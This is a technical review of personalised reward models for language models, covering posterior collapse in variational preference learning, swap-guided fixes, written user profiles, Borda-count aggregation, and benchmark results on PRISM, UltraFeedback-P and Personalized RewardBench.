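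Demographic details may do little to help predict a user's choices. When *SynthesizeMe!* tested Llama models on predicting PRISM participants' choices, adding these details raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for the 3B model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for the 8B model. For the 70B model, accuracy was 54.4% without the details and 53.9% with them. A policy that relies on them risks stereotyping people for a small gain at best.

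Nam's team argues that readable summaries offer some protection, because a system could show users what it has inferred and let them edit or delete it. Users couldn't review a latent vector this way. Editing would let them correct obvious mistakes about themselves, but it wouldn't stop flattery they like, and it works only if the policy follows the edited text. The team also recommends removing sensitive information before training, since a summary can reveal a private fact as easily as a preference for short answers.

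## Why reward models ignore the user they are given

A policy can adapt to its users only if the reward changes with the user, but often the reward barely changes. Some reward models given a user context predict choices no better than pooled models. In the clearest cases, the models return the same scores for every user.

### How a latent vector loses its effect

In variational preference learning, the encoder learns only through the reward network. It gets a useful training signal when a different $z$ would have improved a prediction. At the start of training, $z$ is mostly noise, but the answers are already informative because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Posterior collapse can then develop in four steps.

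1. The reward network learns to predict most choices from the prompt and the two answers.
2. Since $z$ only adds noise to these predictions, the network learns to give it little weight.
3. The encoder now receives almost no signal about what would make $z$ useful.
4. The penalty still pulls every user's posterior towards the prior. Nothing pulls the other way, so the posteriors end up there.

Kim and Kim attribute the reward model's neglect of the user to noisy comparisons that are hard to compress and a reward network that already sees the full text. They found that the encoder's output carried some signal early in training, then drifted to the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1. By then, replacing a user's $z$ with random noise barely changed the predicted probability of that user's choices.

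The way $z$ enters the reward network makes the second step easier. Poddar and colleagues append it to the embedding $e$ of each answer. If the network were linear, the reward would be $a\cdot e + b\cdot z$, and the gap between two answers would be

$$(a\cdot e_w + b\cdot z) - (a\cdot e_l + b\cdot z) = a\cdot(e_w - e_l).$$

Any part of the reward that depends only on the latent vector $z$ cancels when two answers are compared, so $z$ can affect a predicted choice only by changing how the network weights the features of an answer. A network that receives $z$ as extra inputs has to learn these interactions in its nonlinear layers.

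With a large enough penalty, collapse is the best solution to the training objective. Suppose two equally common types of user choose consistently and disagree on a share $c$ of pairs. On those pairs, a model that knows the user's type can predict the choice with certainty instead of guessing, which raises the average log-likelihood by $c\ln 2$. Telling the types apart adds at least $\beta \ln 2$ to the penalty, so it improves the objective only if $\beta$ is below $c$. Noise in users' choices lowers this threshold. If users pick their preferred answer 73% of the time, as in the running example, $\beta$ has to be below about $0.16c$, or 0.016 when the types disagree on a tenth of the pairs.

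On UltraFeedback-P, Kim and Kim's largest $\beta$ was 0.00003, far below any such threshold, and they still saw collapse. Using $z$ would have improved the objective, but the model didn't learn to use it.

### When ignoring the user is correct

A reward model should ignore the user if users don't differ. Poddar and colleagues tested this by keeping only the simulated user who judges answers by honesty. Variational preference learning predicted 77.16% of choices, about the same as the 77.04% predicted by a pooled model.

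In most datasets, users agree on some comparisons and disagree on others, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles the disagreements. The Pets dataset has two kinds of user, who rank four animals and disagree on only one of the six possible comparisons, cats against dogs. A pooled model scored 94.9% on all comparisons but only 63.3% on the cat–dog pairs. Variational preference learning scored 100% on both. *When Personalization Meets Reality*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues, accounts for this by testing methods at varying levels of disagreement between users.

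Real training data can also let a reward model ignore the user even when preferences differ between users. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a typical comparison has one annotator and one label. A large network can fit that label by memorising which answer won. Memorising fails when the same pair appears twice with opposite labels from different people, because only the user context distinguishes the two cases.

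### Collapse on UltraFeedback-P

Kim and Kim trained reward models from Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters, using up to eight comparisons from each simulated user. They tried three values of $\beta$ and repeated each run with three random seeds. UF-P-2 is the two-user version of the data, and UF-P-4 adds users who judge by instruction-following or truthfulness.

They measured collapse with active units, the share of the 1,024 latent dimensions whose posterior mean has a variance across users above 0.005. The table gives results for the middle value of $\beta$, 0.000003. VPL is variational preference learning and SPL is swap-guided preference learning, their own method.

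| Data and model | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

On UF-P-4, variational preference learning had no active units with either model at any of the three values of $\beta$, so it had become a pooled reward model with an unused input.

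On UF-P-2 with the smaller model, 0% of units were active at the lowest $\beta$, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the highest. If the penalty were the main cause of collapse, collapse should have been least likely at the lowest $\beta$. Accuracy also stayed between 62.0% and 62.4% at all three settings, so the 88% of dimensions that varied at the middle $\beta$ did not help predict choices.

An encoder can easily produce such useless variation because its input includes the text of a user's comparisons as well as the choices. Two users with the same preferences therefore get different vectors if they judged different pairs. The count of active units includes this variation too. The same thing happened on UF-P-4 when the smaller model received only two to four comparisons per user, with 31% of the units active and accuracy at 56.9%, the same as for a pooled model.

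The measure can also err in the other direction. At these small values of $\beta$ the scale of $z$ is nearly arbitrary, so an encoder that maps two kinds of user to −0.05 and +0.05 could carry all the necessary information and still fall below the threshold. The noise test avoids this problem because it replaces $z$ and checks whether the predictions change.

### Training with mirrored users

Kim and Kim based their remedy on an experiment on Pets. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's comparisons and ran the encoder on both the original and swapped versions. The outputs were the same in a collapsed run, but in a run that worked, the posterior mean changed sign and the variance did not change. Both versions contain the same text, so the test isolates the effect of the user's choices.

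Swap-guided preference learning trains the encoder to behave this way from the start. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of the variance, it adds the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An encoder that ignores the choices gives both versions the same mean, so the first term reaches its maximum of 1. The first term is 0 when the means point in opposite directions. The second term, which has a weight $\eta$ of 0.1, keeps the variances alike.

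A cosine ignores length, so tiny opposite mean vectors satisfy the loss as well as large ones do. The loss therefore can't by itself make the reward network use $z$. Mirroring is also only a rough model of people. Suppose a reward has a shared part and a personal part, $r = r_0(x,y) + z\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Changing the sign of $z$ reverses only the personal part, but mirroring a user reverses both, so the mirrored user also prefers wrong answers to correct ones. This does less damage than it could because the method uses mirrored users only to shape the encoder and never trains the reward network to fit their preferences.

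The second component is the flow, the series of learned steps that reshapes the encoder's Gaussian. The encoder also outputs a context vector $c$, and running it on the swapped choices gives $c_{\text{swap}}$. The method splits $c$ into $c_d = \tfrac12(c-c_{\text{swap}})$, which changes sign when the choices are swapped, and $c_s = \tfrac12(c+c_{\text{swap}})$, which doesn't. Each step is then

$$z_k = \mu_k(z_{k-1},c_d) + \sigma_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1}.$$

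The part that depends on the direction of the choices shifts the vector, and the rest rescales it. This gives the user's choices a second way to affect $z$, without going through the Gaussian mean.

The third component, adaptive conditioning, replaces the appended $z$ with $e' = \gamma(z)\odot e + b(z)$. Because $\gamma(z)$ multiplies the features of each answer, the latent vector no longer cancels when two answers are compared, even if the rest of the network is linear.

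Kim and Kim tested the components separately on UF-P-4 with the larger model:

| Components | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored-user loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive conditioning | 57.0% | 0% |
| Mirrored-user loss and conditioning | 56.9% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| Flow and mirrored-user loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

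The flow is essential here, and it needs one of the other two components but not both. With the smaller model, both of those components helped. Removing the mirrored-user loss from the full method cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, although 79% of the units stayed active. Using an ordinary flow instead of one that splits the context vector cut it to 59.5%. More steps didn't always help, since the larger model reached 62.2% with two steps and 61.9% with four.

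Conditioning mattered most with noisy data. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the choices, the full method scored 61.4% with the smaller model, against 58.1% without conditioning. The full method adds less than 2% to training time, but its gain on UF-P-2 is only about one percentage point, and all the users in these tests are simulated.

### Why the first results looked so much better

Poddar and colleagues' method scored 74.8% on UF-P-2 with GPT-2, against 49.8% for a pooled model. The gap also appeared with Llama 2 7B, at 76.4% against 47.2% in a single run. Kim and Kim got about 62% for both methods on a dataset with the same name.

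The pooled score of 62.3% shows that Kim and Kim's test data differ from UF-P-2. Poddar's team kept only pairs on which users disagree in UF-P-2, and each pair appears with both answers as the winner, so a model that ignores the user can't do better than chance. Such a model can score 62.3% on the later test only if the users agree on at least about a quarter of the pairs. Kim and Kim describe no filter for disagreement.

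The dataset sizes also suggest that Kim and Kim's data wasn't filtered for disagreement. The original filters left about 4,000 pairs per user in UF-P-2 and about 7,500 in UF-P-4, whereas Kim and Kim's versions both have 30,839 samples for each kind of user. A filter for disagreement would be unlikely to leave identical numbers, because four users disagree about more pairs than two do. The sizes are not conclusive, since one pair can appear in several samples with different histories. Poddar and colleagues published scripts that generate the data, and other teams can run or adapt them with different settings, so datasets with the same name may not test the same thing.

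Agreed pairs explain why the pooled model rose from 50% to 62%, but they don't fully explain why variational preference learning fell from 75% to 62%. Suppose a model with the right user context predicts 77% of choices, as in the honesty-only test, and a pooled model does equally well on agreed pairs. Then about 55% of the later pairs are contested, and a model that correctly identified its users could still reach 77%.

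The users' histories also contained information that could identify them. With 55% of pairs contested, only about one in 500 histories of eight comparisons would contain no contested pair. But the encoder had to learn which comparisons identified the user, whereas in the original UF-P-2 every comparison did. Poddar's team also trained without the penalty. Training the same model on both versions of the dataset, with and without a penalty, would show how much each difference matters.

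### Profiles written in words

A written profile avoids posterior collapse because it doesn't use an encoder, but the reward model can still fail to connect the profile with the answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 queries, for which Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the answers that fit the user's personal criteria and the answers that violate them. Human annotators rated the fitting answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria, and the violating ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The difference in general quality was much smaller.

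Without any profile, the best model chose the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The paper attributes this to overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. Style may contribute too. A simple classifier given only how often an answer used common words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%, higher than a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. The paper treats this 65% ceiling as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but the result still means that a good part of the above-chance accuracy needs no knowledge of the user.

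Standard reward models became less accurate when the researchers added raw profiles of a user's past questions and the stories behind them. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the profile and the current query into a list of likely criteria. When given that list, the reward models were as accurate as they had been without a profile, and often more accurate.

Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the true criteria. A strong model can therefore easily judge answers against known criteria, and the hard part is working out the criteria. It is uncertain how much of that 20-point gap better inference could close, because ten old questions may not reveal what somebody wants from a new answer.

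Tao and colleagues make the task easier in *PersonaFeedback* by describing the user explicitly. Its 8,298 test cases each ask a model which of two answers suits a persona better. In the easy tier, one answer fits the persona and the other is generic or unsuitable. In the medium and hard tiers, the answers are closer and human evaluators agreed less often. These are the results on questions written for a specific persona:

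| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (a chat model) | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 54.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% |

The three reward models fall furthest behind GPT-4.1 in the easy tier, where the persona should matter most clearly. Skywork's reward model trails by 16 points there and by less than two in the hard tier. ArmoRM does better on medium cases than on easy ones. A model that mostly judged general quality would produce this pattern, because the evaluators also considered helpfulness, and a generic answer can be good.

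Explicit personas raised accuracy significantly in Tao's tests, but retrieving relevant material from the user's history did no better than providing no persona. *Personalized RewardBench* similarly found that a list of criteria helped but raw history didn't.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* compares methods on real people's choices. It keeps only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seem suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. It tests variational preference learning; group preference optimization (GPO), which predicts new choices from embeddings of old ones; and PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences.

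| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 54.8% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |

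No method is best on every dataset, and the margins of error on Chatbot Arena are four to six points, so most of the differences there mean little. Variational preference learning does best on PRISM, which has far more data, but it reaches only 58% there, compared with 75% on simulated users. The filter also selects pairs on which *judges* disagree. Some of these pairs divide people by taste, but others may be close calls that no user context could settle.

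### Reacting to the user in the wrong way

A reward model that ignored profiles completely would score the same with and without them. The drop in *Personalized RewardBench* therefore reveals another failure, in which the profile changes the scores in ways that don't match the user's preferences.

Adding user information also helped some fine-tuned models and hurt others. The researchers trained five kinds of reward model on two Llama models and tested each on three subjects. User information raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons with the eight-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with the three-billion-parameter one. For PAL on lifestyle questions, accuracy rose by 7.4 points with the larger model and fell by 6.1 with the smaller. Some of these comparisons understate the effect of a profile, because the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe versions labelled "without profile" still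 received some user context, and the versions with a profile added a summary to it.

A user's statement about a health condition or disability could cause the same kind of arbitrary reaction. If a user mentions having dyslexia, one reward model might start to favour short answers and another detailed step-by-step ones, though neither was trained on enough choices by dyslexic users to predict what they prefer. The answers the user gets would then depend on which reward model the developer happened to pick. The statement can reverse the ranking of two answers if it changes the gap between their scores.

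Developers can check whether a reward model ignores the user by holding the prompt and answers fixed and changing only the statement about the user. If the gap between the answers' rewards changes, the model is using the statement. Testing whether it uses the statement correctly requires choices made by people who fit the description.

### Making the user context matter

One remedy is to build user contexts from comparisons that divide people. In Pets, every history consisted of cat–dog comparisons, even when everybody agreed on most of the choices to be predicted. That may be why variational preference learning succeeded there although the answers alone explained 95% of choices. Developers first need several people to judge the same pairs, to find out which ones are contested. The approach suits contexts better than test sets, because a reward model evaluated only on contested pairs may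 look far more useful than it would be in ordinary conversation.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to written contexts. They built pairs of examples with the same prompt and answers but different contexts that reverse which answer is preferred. A model that ignores the context can't get both examples right. Existing preference models benefited from added context but didn't make full use of it. A reward model fine-tuned on the new data handled context better than GPT-4 on the tested datasets.

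The choice of rejected answers matters for the same reason. Tao and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen answer with the persona and the rejected answer without it. This improved results on personalised tests, but a model could learn from such data to prefer any answer with personal touches, whoever the user is. Using an answer tailored to a *different* persona as the rejected one would prevent this.

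Poddar's team paired each comparison with several samples of the same user's history, which addresses a different problem. With only one history per comparison, the network can memorise which history goes with which outcome. Several histories with the same outcome encourage the encoder to extract what they have in common. But if the answer alone predicts the outcome, adding more histories does not push the network to use $z$.

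Contrastive losses train a reward model to use the user it is given by penalising it for treating different users alike. The mirrored-user loss applies this penalty in the encoder. A developer could also apply one in the reward network, by requiring a user's own context to predict that user's choices better than another user's context does. This loss would have to apply only to contested pairs. On agreed pairs, the other user's context should predict the choice equally well, so the network could satisfy the loss only by making its predictions for the other user worse.

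Text summaries, such as those Nam and colleagues train a model to write, move the difficult step out of the reward model. To check its summaries before using them, *SynthesizeMe!* has a language model guess why the user chose each answer, discards explanations that lead to wrong predictions, and tests the rest on held-out choices. With the eight-billion-parameter judge, the resulting prompts added eight points on Chatbot Arena but only about two on PRISM. The three-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing on either, so a good description of the user helps only if the reward model can apply it.

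## What a policy learns from a reward model that ignores the user

A reward model that ignores its user context still returns a score for every answer, so policy training runs as usual. The resulting policy treats all users alike, and changing the training user distribution $\rho$ doesn't fix this.

### Why sampling other users doesn't help

Suppose the reward is a shared score plus a term that depends only on the prompt and the user:

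$$r(x,y,u) = s(x,y) + c(x,u).$$

The best policy for this reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,u) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\tau}\,e^{c(x,u)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y')/\tau}\,e^{c(x,u)/\tau}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y')/\tau}}.$$

The factor $e^{c(x,u)/\tau}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The result contains neither $u$ nor $\rho$. A policy that isn't given the user has the same optimum, because averaging over $\rho$ only replaces $c$ with its average. The optimum is also the same for a policy that has to infer the user, whatever it infers.

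Kang states this invariance for choices among any number of answers. A policy can adapt to the user only if the *difference* between two answers' rewards changes with the user.

If users come with their own prompts, $\rho$ still affects which prompts the policy is trained on, but not which answer to a given prompt is best.

### The annotators' preferences decide

The shared score $s$ comes from the annotators' pooled choices. Developers who want a different policy have to change the comparisons that train the reward model, for example by giving more weight to comparisons from a minority of annotators.

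As Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, a reward fitted to such choices ranks answers by Borda count. The name comes from an election rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. For answers from a set $\mathcal{A}$, the equivalent score is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly paired answers and a reward function that can give each answer any score. A policy that only maximised the reward would pick the Borda winner. With a penalty, the policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, but the theorem covers only the order of the scores.

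The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two answers, but with more it can depend on which other answers are in the set. Suppose 75% of annotators like a short answer best, then a medium one, then long ones. The other 25% like the medium answer best, then long ones, and the short one least. The table gives the average number of other answers that each answer beats when everyone chooses consistently.

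| Answers in the data | Short | Medium | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short, one medium, one long | 1.50 | 1.25 | Short |
| One short, one medium, three long | 3.00 | 3.25 | Medium |

Adding two long answers changes the winner, although three-quarters of annotators still prefer the short answer to the medium one. With the extra answers, the minority ranks the short answer further below the medium one, while the majority still ranks the two next to each other.

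Siththaranjan's team also shows that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' rankings. Percentiles don't measure how much better one answer is than the next, so a strong need can count no more than a mild preference. No algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The pooled ranking does match average utility when disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, but differences between kinds of user rarely act that way.

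The team measured the effect of missing context on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so the missing context is the labelling instruction rather than the person. A reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. One version of the team's distributional method cut the rate to 13% when it ranked answers by the low end of their predicted scores. It was only two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at predicting helpfulness choices. Developers who can't make a reward model use its context may still be able to use this method to avoid answers that some annotators strongly reject.

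### The running example with a collapsed reward

In the running example, 75% of annotators pick the short answer 73% of the time and the rest pick it 27% of the time. Overall, annotators pick it in 61.5% of comparisons, so a collapsed reward model learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$ in its favour. With $\tau = 0.5$, the policy's odds of giving the short answer are $e^{0.47/0.5} \approx 2.56$, which is a probability of 0.72.

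The middle row of the table shows a reward model that still has a small user effect, which adds 0.05 to the gap for type A and subtracts 0.05 for type B.

| Reward model | Reward gap, type A | Reward gap, type B | Type A gets short | Type B gets short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Small user effect | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Collapsed | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

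With the collapsed model, type B gets the short answer 72% of the time even if policy training samples only type B. Retraining the reward model on equal numbers of comparisons from each type would bring the gap to 0, and the policy would then give the short answer 50% of the time. That would treat the types equally, but neither would get a personalised answer.

The small user effect doesn't help much either. If the policy can't see its user, changing $\rho$ moves the probability of the short answer only between 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.12 to 0.88 under a sound reward. Weakening the penalty makes things worse for type B, because the gap still has the wrong sign. At $\tau = 0.1$, type B would get the short answer 99% of the time. GRPO, which discards the size of a gap between two answers, would train the same policy for both types. But on a prompt where the shared scores tie, GRPO would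 magnify the small user effect, whether it reflected a real preference or noise.

Collapse also loses the benefit of knowing the user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes this benefit using a game in which a player learns who the user is, then chooses between two answers. With a collapsed reward model, the player makes the same choice for everyone. In the running example, this satisfies users 62% of the time instead of 73%.

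### Why average reward looks normal

Developers usually monitor training by plotting the average reward, but the collapsed reward model also calculates that average. If it scores the long answer 0 and the short one 0.47, the average rises from 0.24 to 0.34 for both user types, while type B's true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.28.

Plotting the average for each user can also mislead. Suppose the reward model adds 2 to every score for type B. Training only on type B would then end with an average reward of 2.34, and training only on type A with 0.34, even though the two policies are identical. A developer who chose $\rho$ by average reward would pick type B because of an arbitrary constant. The difference could also look like evidence that the reward model uses the user context.

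### Testing the reward model

The most direct test is to give the reward model another person's context and measure how much worse it predicts the original person's choices. In the table, the replacement context comes from a random annotator, who may be of the same type as the original person. The last column shows the average drop in the log-likelihood of a choice.

| Reward model | Accuracy, right user | Accuracy, random user | Fall in log-likelihood |
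|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 73% | 56% | 0.17 nats |
| Small user effect | 62% | 62% | 0.009 nats |
| Collapsed | 62% | 62% | 0 |

The small user effect never changes which answer scores higher, so log-likelihood detects it but accuracy does not. A small fall in either measure could mean that the reward model ignores users or that users agree, so the test needs answer pairs on which people are known to differ.

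Kim and Kim's mirrored-user test computes the root-mean-square difference between the encoder's outputs for a person's original and reversed choices. It doesn't check whether the reward network uses those outputs. On Pets, Kim and Kim present a run with the eight-billion-parameter model as collapsed, but variational preference learning averaged 75% accuracy with that model, compared with 61% for a pooled reward. Either that run was unusual or the encoder was passing on some useful information that the test missed.

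Their noise test covers the reward network as well. It compares a latent vector $z$ from the user's posterior with a random vector $\epsilon$ from the prior:

$$\log P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x,z) - \log P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x,\epsilon).$$

An average near zero means that the user's vector predicts choices no better than noise. A large difference is harder to interpret. If the encoder puts every user near zero, a standard normal draw is far from anything the reward network was trained on and may disrupt its predictions even if $z$ contains no useful information about the user. Using another annotator's vector instead of noise avoids this problem.

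Counting active units, the latent dimensions whose posterior mean varies across users, takes less compute because it doesn't run the reward network. A count of zero is a warning sign, but a high count is weak evidence of success, as the results on UF-P-2 showed. Computing the variance between original and mirrored histories would remove the variation that comes from the text. The count doesn't apply to written profiles, which have no latent dimensions.

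### Testing the policy

To test a policy, we can score the answers it writes for each user under every user's reward. Let $M_{uv}$ be the average reward, according to user $v$, of the answers the policy writes for user $u$. The collapsed model below includes the extra 2 for type B.

| Answers written for | Sound: type A's reward | Sound: type B's reward | Collapsed: type A's reward | Collapsed: type B's reward |
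|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 2.34 |
| Type B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 2.34 |

Under the sound reward, each type does best with its own answers. Under the collapsed one, the columns differ but the rows don't. A single number captures this:

$$M_{AA} + M_{BB} - M_{AB} - M_{BA}.$$

Any constant added to one user's rewards cancels out. The result is 1.52 for the sound model, 0.004 for the one with a small user effect and 0 for the collapsed one. At the ideal optimum, the result equals $\tau$ times the sum of the divergences between the two users' policies in both directions. The test can't detect a reward model that has the two types mixed up, because that model would give high rewards to the wrong answers, and only people's own choices can reveal the error.

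Developers can also measure how much the answers depend on the user without using a reward model:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies for all users. With equal shares of both types, this is 0.33 nats under the sound reward, 0.001 under the small user effect and 0 after collapse. To estimate it, a developer generates answers for one user and computes their probabilities under other users' contexts.

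Answers that depend on the user aren't necessarily better. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised dialogue, answers written with a user profile won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier conversation and 41.2% when there was. The paper suggests that profiles and conversations reveal some of the same information. Length may also matter, since the assistants that shortened their answers most when given a profile tended to lose more often.

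A policy's answers can also depend on the user because the reference policy's answers do. The cancellation above relies on a reference policy that doesn't see the user, but a language model can read a written persona before any reinforcement learning. Suppose the reference policy gives each type its preferred answer 70% of the time. After training against the collapsed reward, type A gets the short answer 86% of the time and type B gets it 52% of the time. The answers still differ by type, but type B's chance of getting the long answer has fallen from 70% to 48%. Developers should therefore run the test before and after training.

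### Telling the two failures apart

If a policy gives every user the same answers, the reward model may be at fault, or the policy may have failed to learn from a sound reward. Scoring one fixed set of answers for several users can show which is the case. The set has to include answers that different users are known to prefer, not just the policy's own. If the policy never writes long answers, for example, its samples can't show whether the reward model would favour a long answer for type B.

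Best-of-$n$ sampling is a practical way to do this. The reference policy writes $n$ answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest for the user. In the running example with $n = 8$, a sound reward model picks the short answer for type A and the long one for type B, each 99.6% of the time. A collapsed reward model picks the short answer for both types 99.6% of the time. If best-of-$n$ gives different users different answers but the trained policy doesn't, the problem is in the policy.

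The remedies differ too. If the policy causes the problem, a larger network, a weaker penalty, longer training or a different $\rho$ may help. The policy was the cause in Lee and colleagues' humour and helpfulness experiment, since sampling more extreme weights restored the range of trade-offs. If the reward model causes the problem, more policy training only moves the outputs for every user closer to the annotators' pooled preference.

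### Reward accuracy and the quality of answers

A reward model that predicts individual choices well may still be a poor guide for writing answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, using reward-guided decoding instead of reinforcement learning because they consider training a policy for every user impractical. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens (pieces of words), and the system picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward. "Policy accuracy" is the share of comparisons in which this combined score ranks the user's chosen answer above the rejected one.

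The table compares personalised methods with pooled reward models on three datasets, for users outside the training set. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy, which is 1 if both put the methods in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | New users | Pooled reward accuracy | Personalised reward accuracy | Rank correlation |
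|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 31 | 73.7% | 65.3% to 87.0% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| PRISM | 139 | 77.9% | 52.8% to 74.3% | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Pref-LaMP | 126 | 85.0% | 43.6% to 85.0% | Not reported |

The pooled column shows the team's main pooled model, which beat every personalised method at predicting choices on PRISM. Variational preference learning was 9.5 points less accurate than the pooled model there, but it had the highest policy accuracy, at 64% to 66%. On TL;DR, a simple method with a small network for each user had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% that unguided language models reached. Personalisation did work for one method, LoRE, which mixes shared reward functions using weights for each user and had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. The TL;DR correlations are imprecise because only eight methods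 have both scores.

Pref-LaMP also tests the text that the system writes. Its users are researchers, and the system writes titles for their abstracts. Rezk and colleagues compare each title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. With a seven-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt beat the best personalised reward method by about three points. With models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, some personalised rewards gave small gains over an unguided model, but a pooled reward did about as well.

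The same experiment shows how misleading a reward model's scores can be when it rates answers it helped generate. The pooled model scored the answers it had guided higher than unguided ones 99.9% of the time. GenARM, another pooled method, also scored its guided titles higher in nearly every case, even though they were slightly less similar to the researchers' own titles by ROUGE-1.

These results don't show what would happen with reinforcement learning. Guided decoding uses the reward model to score unfinished answers, while most reward models are trained on complete ones. GenARM, which learns token-level rewards, did no better, so this mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Pref-LaMP is also a weak test of personal preference. In each comparison, only one title belongs to the abstract in the prompt, so a model can learn which to choose without any information about the researcher. That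 probably helps explain the pooled model's 85%.

### Best-of-n and PPO

*Personalized RewardBench* used six reward models to guide a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, once by picking the best of 16 answers and once by training with PPO. A larger Qwen model then judged the answers against each user's criteria. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
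|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final score is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper concludes that its benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, but six models are too few to support this. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy with both methods, and without it the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show that each model's accuracy was measured precisely, but they don't show that the correlation would hold for other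 models.

The experiment also provides little evidence about personalisation. None of the six reward models received a user profile, so they could reward only qualities that many users' criteria share. Two of the PPO policies scored below the untrained model's average of 0.136, perhaps because the researchers set the penalty for diverging from the reference policy to zero, so nothing discouraged the policies from exploiting errors in the reward.

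### Evidence of gains

Other researchers report that personalised rewards improve answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used a personalised ranking model to choose among 64 answers, which avoids scoring unfinished text. On all nine datasets, the answers it chose were closer to the reference texts than those chosen by four general reward models. It beat the best of them by 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest shared sequence of words. General reward models sometimes did worse with more answers to choose from. Some of the personalised model's lead may come from training on similar text rather than from using information about the user. A comparison with a pooled ranking model trained on the same data would help test this.

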